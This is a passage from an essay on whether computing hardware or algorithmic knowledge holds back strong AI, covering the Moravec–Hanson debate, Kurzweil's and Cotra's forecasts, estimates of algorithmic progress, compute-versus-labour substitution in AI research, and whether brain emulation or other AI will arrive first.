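McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) did ask about emulation in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a survey of 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains in the hope of future revival. The respondents considered whole brain emulation the revival method most likely to be developed first, but disagreed about whether it would be genuine revival. Most agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, so they weren't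 disagreeing only about whether the information would survive. The sample is small, and McKenzie and colleagues expect practitioners to be more optimistic than other scientists. The question about genuine revival also combines consciousness with identity, because an emulation could be conscious without being the person who died.

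## Whether hardware or algorithmic knowledge holds strong AI back

The builders of a machine that does human work have to know which resource they are short of, whether or not the machine would have a mind. A resource is a binding constraint if having more of it, with the others held fixed, would bring the goal nearer. A bakery with ten ovens but flour for only one batch can't bake more bread by buying another oven, so its binding constraint is flour. Two resources can both be binding if more of either would help.

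The usual candidates for what holds back strong AI, in the capability sense, are computing hardware and knowledge of the right algorithms. Brain emulation differs because its main bottleneck is data about brains.

### Trading hardware against algorithms

Better algorithms can partly make up for slower hardware, and faster hardware for worse algorithms. A simple model assumes that performance depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is the number of operations the computer performs and A is the algorithm's efficiency relative to a baseline algorithm. If a task takes an effective compute of 10^25, the baseline algorithm needs 10^25 operations, while one that is ten times as efficient needs 10^24. On a graph of hardware against algorithmic efficiency, these combinations lie on a curve of equal performance.

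Chess provides two points on such a curve. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with special chess chips, beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, today's Stockfish program would play as well on an ordinary 486 PC from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 on a 1997 PC. It estimates that better software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000.

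The PCs of 1994 could have played chess at champion level if anyone had known how to program them to do it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines its title term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Once somebody writes the software, many copies could run almost immediately.

Hardware and algorithmic knowledge can substitute for each other only within limits. A chess program that picks its moves at random doesn't play better on a faster computer, and no algorithm can play chess on a machine too small to store the position. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the field was near the first limit. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought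 the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

### Computer power as the pacing factor

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as quickly as researchers get faster machines. One of his examples was software that reads printed text. When common computers reached 10 MIPS (million instructions per second), programmers built good text-reading programs by hand, with rules for the parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He predicted that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second), his estimate of the whole brain's computing power, in the 2020s.

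The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had chosen fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers avoided because they knew processor speed limited progress in them. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where there was no particular reason to expect progress to follow hardware. Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if its funders dismissed most researchers and gave the rest supercomputers.

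Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, although other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. He worked out some of those cases, assuming that a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves annually, and human-level AI takes 10^8 MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware is fast enough |
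|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 basic computer | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Moravec's calculation redistributes the computers but leaves out the salaries saved. With those included, each of 500 researchers could have three basic computers instead of two. In any case, he thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck and a small group has few chances to be lucky.

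Hanson answered that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers achieve with a given amount of computing. He pointed out that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait until hardware was cheap, and then hire millions of people on the same day. The plan is absurd because ideas usually build on earlier ones and take time to develop, which is a good argument against treating hardware as the only constraint.

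### Kurzweil's dates and the software objection

Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030, according to a passage quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* (2021). He also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI will pass as human by 2029, as described in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

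AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for a later date, 2045. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's spending would therefore add 10^26 calculations per second, which Kurzweil considered equal to the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, the capacity added each year would be a billion times that of all human brains, the point he called the singularity. AI Impacts objects that the argument doesn't explain why the great disruption should come at a billion times human capacity rather than soon after computers match it.

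Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone was not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. AI Impacts points out that he never used this growth to estimate how many years it would take to understand the brain. Without that estimate, he didn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

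The computer scientist Jaron Lanier rejected the whole approach in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge. Hardware kept getting faster, he wrote, but programmers didn't get much better at writing software. He gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It once took an hour, but ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it ran all night because he had more files and the disk's connection hadn't kept pace with its size. He also argued that large programs are brittle, meaning a small error can make the whole program fail. He thought faster chips would not overcome such problems without new ideas.

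Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, made a similar point in his book *Human Compatible*. The Next Web's 2020 review of the book quotes him: "It's not hardware that is holding AI back; it's software." He thought the most important missing step was a way for machines to discover useful abstract actions, such as standing up, without a person defining them. But he accepted that faster machines help research by shortening experiments.

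### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, sold for $1,599 in 2022, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. It performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to his 10^14 instructions per second. Gwern, an independent researcher, calls Moravec's similar forecast from 1988 "remarkably accurate". Kurzweil was too optimistic about price by a factor of about 1,000. At the V100's price in 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, while his figure for all of humanity implies about 10^16 per brain.

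Moravec wrongly expected that AI research would have to wait until brain-level computing power became cheap. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were already available. But companies now spend far more than that on training a single model, because they can sell copies of it to millions of customers.

Kurzweil's date for the software may prove fairly accurate. In a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been prompted to play a character, and took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The Kapor bet requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, though, since language models didn't come from reverse-engineering the brain.

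In 2017, AI Impacts estimated when a computer would match the brain's operations per second at the price of human labour. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the formula

T = log_R(H/C)

where T is the waiting time in years, H is the required number of FLOP/s per dollar, C is the number that a dollar bought in 2017, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. A worker paid $100 an hour around the clock for three years would cost $2.6 million, so AI Impacts divided its estimate for the brain by that sum and got 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The answer ranged from 14 years earlier to 41 years later, and AI Impacts put the chance that such hardware already existed at 30 percent. Nvidia's chief executive has quoted $30,000 to $40,000 for chips of the B200's generation. At that price a dollar buys 5 to 7 × 10^10 FLOP/s, well within the range.

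AI Impacts reasoned that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware. Each year that passes between the two weakens the case for hardware as the only constraint. Lanier and Russell were therefore right that speed alone wasn't enough, but less right about how the software would improve. Since 2020, much of the progress has come from training similar kinds of network on more data with more hardware, without programmers first working out how to code the abilities by hand.

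### When compute and data produce the software

Training lets engineers use computation in place of much of the detailed knowledge they would otherwise need. As Carlsmith explains, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from about 5 million games against itself, so its programmers didn't have to know which positions were good. Engineers still have to know how to build a system that learns.

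In 1998, Moravec expected that factories would use computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's to do the learning, and then copy the results into many robots. The important hardware question was therefore how much computation training would take, but most forecasts compared the brain with the hardware needed to run a finished program.

In the first 32 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds, a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took more, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It describes xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing speed.

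| Brain, FLOP/s | Upbringing, FLOP | GPT-4's training compared with an upbringing | Grok 4's training compared with an upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | a fifth | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

If 10^13 FLOP/s is right, then by 2020 AI companies had trained a model with more computation than a brain performs while growing up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 was far from human-level, so on this estimate the brain must learn much more from each operation, and better algorithms could greatly improve AI on existing hardware. The central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s supports the same conclusion less strongly. Google exceeded the corresponding total in 2022 with PaLM, a language model that took about 2.5 × 10^24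 FLOP to train and was also far from human-level.

If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used less computation than a brain does while growing up, and the largest training runs passed that amount only recently. Hardware could then have held AI back until a few years ago, which would make the rapid improvement since GPT-4 easier to explain. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, a company would need 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute to match it. But existing systems solve difficult mathematics problems with far less, so for such tasks a machine evidently doesn't have to match the brain's computation at that level of detail.

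The comparison leaves out evolution, which has already shaped a newborn's brain. Evolution can't have specified every connection, since, as Moravec notes, the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. But the genome could still specify good learning rules and instincts, which engineers would have to discover for themselves. A child also has a body and chooses much of what she looks at, so her experience may teach her more than the same amount of text would.

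The figures for AI models are also uncertain. Companies usually keep them secret, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 largely on vague public statements by xAI, and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, speculative. A threefold error would not affect the conclusions for 10^13 or 10^21, but it could matter for 10^17.

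### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons like these to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such an AI using several biological anchors. These ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up to the computation all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.

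Cotra gave most weight to anchors between these extremes. For these, she assumed a network that performs about as many operations per second as the brain, and extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how many training examples it would need. The total computation also depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. For instance, training on 10^15 examples lasting 100 seconds each, at 10^16 FLOP/s, would take 10^33 FLOP. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Hans Moravec* gives about the same total for Cotra's estimate.

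Cotra then projected how hardware prices, spending and algorithms would change, and calculated when somebody could afford the training. Her median date was about 2050 in 2020, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized this method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). His main objection was that an AI will use computation differently from a brain, so the brain's total is little help in estimating how much the AI will need. He compared the method to arguing that, because the brain runs on 20 watts, AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also objected to projecting algorithmic progress as a smooth trend, because a single discovery such as the transformer can change how much computation a task takes.

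Yudkowsky cited Moravec as a warning, saying he had used reasoning like Cotra's to predict strong AI for about 2010. That may be unfair to Moravec, whose forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) was about hardware. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain's power by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. The scene wiki reports one defence of Cotra's approach, which is that Moravec had left out the much greater computation needed for training. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the deeper problem was using the brain as a guide at all.

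Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he found the framework more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a date. His reply is a good defence of the high estimates. If training with today's methods would certainly succeed at 10^33 FLOP, then strong AI should arrive by the time that much computation becomes affordable, though a better method might make it possible much earlier. But the 20-watt objection still applies to reading the median as a prediction.

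Events since 2021 support part of each view. Companies have made great progress by increasing training compute, as Cotra assumed they would. They have also got much further than most people would have expected with training runs about two million times smaller than 10^33 FLOP. The brain-based totals now look too high for many kinds of cognitive work, which fits Yudkowsky's objection.

### How fast algorithms improve

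Comparisons of Cotra's 2020 estimate with later training runs must also adjust for better algorithms. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed over 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that relates a model's errors to its size, its training data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months), which means that algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. They found that most of the improvement in performance over the period came from using more compute.

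Text prediction is only one measure of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale and uses it to estimate algorithmic progress. Its estimate is higher and less certain than those from earlier work, but broadly consistent with them. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI reached a much higher figure by estimating how much less compute later models used to match the best earlier models.

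The difference depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. A company that is catching up can reduce the compute it needs by training on a better model's output or buying improved data, but neither necessarily helps the leading company advance further. Catch-up rates are therefore the right measure of how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, but a poor measure of how quickly new abilities appear.

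Earlier work implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations from other papers brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

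Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the gap by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. If one algorithm is twice as efficient as another at 10^18 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, it will be 16 times as efficient at 10^24 FLOP. Including such effects, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers.

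A gain of less than 100 times over 11 years is at most about 1.5 times a year. Someone training small models has therefore benefited much less from new algorithms than the usual figure suggests. *Measuring hardware overhang* contains a hint of the same effect in chess, where neural-network programs lose more strength on slow hardware than older kinds do. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a direct test: running the 1995 champion program and a modern one on both old and new hardware. If the modern program's advantage is much larger on new hardware, part of what looks like better software is better use of bigger machines.

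By most estimates, training compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, or 10,000-fold in total. If the gains from compute and algorithms multiply, each one's share of the growth in effective compute is its share of the logarithm of that growth.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Share of growth due to training compute |
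|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | at most 1.5 times | at least 80% |
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 2.8 times | 61% |
| Scher, catching up | 60 times | 28% |

The choice of estimate also matters for Cotra's forecast, which assumed 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved 2.8 times a year for five years, Grok 4's training would be equivalent to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, still some 11,000 times less than 10^33. At 60 times a year, it would be equivalent to 4 × 10^35 FLOP and would already exceed 10^33. The second result is hard to believe, because nobody could have matched Grok 4 in 2020 merely by training longer on data that didn't exist, and such multiplication means little when the rate is so uncertain.

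Compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods, and the longest runs may reach that limit around 2027. The world's supply of AI computing is growing more slowly than fivefold a year, with new capacity doubling every nine months according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Leading companies have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI warns that their growth could slow once there is little left to take. If that happens, better algorithms will account for more of any further progress.

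### Whether research is short of compute or ideas

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and an idea they can't test may go unused for years. Dettmers gives the example of deep learning, whose basic methods existed in the 1990s but were impractical until graphics chips made training fast enough. Hardware held those methods back, even though a historian might list their later success as an advance in algorithms.

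AI companies' budgets suggest that experiments still need a lot of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a March 2026 analysis found that final training runs made up less than half of spending on research and development compute. Much of the rest presumably goes to testing ideas, including many that fail.

Economists can now estimate the production function that Hanson asked for in 1998. A common form gives research output Y from compute K and labour L:

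Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI systems take over research and multiply labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, output less than doubles, because the shortage of compute limits what the extra researchers can do.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Under their first model, they found that the two substitute well. Their second model also accounted for experiments on leading AI systems needing more compute as those systems grow, and under it they found almost no substitution. Data from four companies over about ten years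 are too limited to show which model is right.

The answer depends on whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. If a method's benefit appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, researchers can't identify it with small tests, and compute is the tighter constraint. But many smaller improvements do carry over to larger models. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that an AI agent had tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program over two days. Around 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent.

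Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, shows AI increasing the supply of compute by a similar method. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test selects the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the software used to train Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Both examples had a quick and reliable measure of success. They are good evidence that AI can search for improvements of a known kind, but weaker evidence that it can find something as new as the transformer.

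Both hardware and algorithmic knowledge therefore seem to be holding strong AI back at present. More compute still improves AI systems and allows more experiments, so Moravec was right about its importance. But current models can't learn anything lasting when their weights stay fixed after training, and nobody knows how much compute, if any, would change that. If lasting learning requires a different learning method, more hardware will help mainly by letting researchers find that method sooner.

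### Whether emulation or other AI comes first

Emulation could in principle avoid the shortage of algorithmic knowledge, because modellers would copy the brain's algorithms without having to understand how they produce intelligence. Hanson used this argument in *The Age of Em* (2016). When he asked AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, they typically said 5 to 10 percent. At that rate the rest would take two to four centuries. He expected emulation within about a century, since it requires only better scans, better models of cells and faster computers.

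Hanson's argument for emulation was reasonable, but his estimate for ordinary AI now looks too pessimistic. AI systems have made great progress on language, mathematics and programming within a decade, while modellers still can't reproduce everything a worm does. Hanson also understates how much modellers need to know to emulate a brain. They can do without a theory of intelligence, but they need to know the rules by which synapses change, which a scan of dead tissue doesn't contain.

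Funding is unlikely to move brain emulation ahead of AI soon. AI companies can sell each improved model and use the revenue to develop the next, but a partial brain emulation has no comparable market. Discoveries made while working toward emulation could also help AI engineers first, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone who learned how the cortex stores memories could use the principle in an artificial neural network long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain.

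Strong AI built by other means could then speed up emulation by correcting errors in wiring maps, which now accounts for most of their cost, and by designing better experiments. It would have less effect on the physical work. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) took about 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with LICONN, a method for expanding tissue and imaging it with a light microscope. At that speed, one microscope would need almost 900,000 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Faster microscopes, and thousands of them, could cut this to about a year, but somebody would have to build them and prepare the tissue.

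Testing an emulation also takes time. To find out whether an emulated mouse forgets at the same rate as a real one over six months, researchers have to keep a real mouse for six months, however fast the emulation runs. Even with excellent AI assistance, a tested human emulation would probably arrive at least a year or two after the AI that made it possible.

Strong AI will probably come before human brain emulation. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, or governments stopped it, while neuroscience continued. Either is possible, but the same events might also slow emulation, which relies on AI to trace neurons and on the AI industry's chips to run its models.
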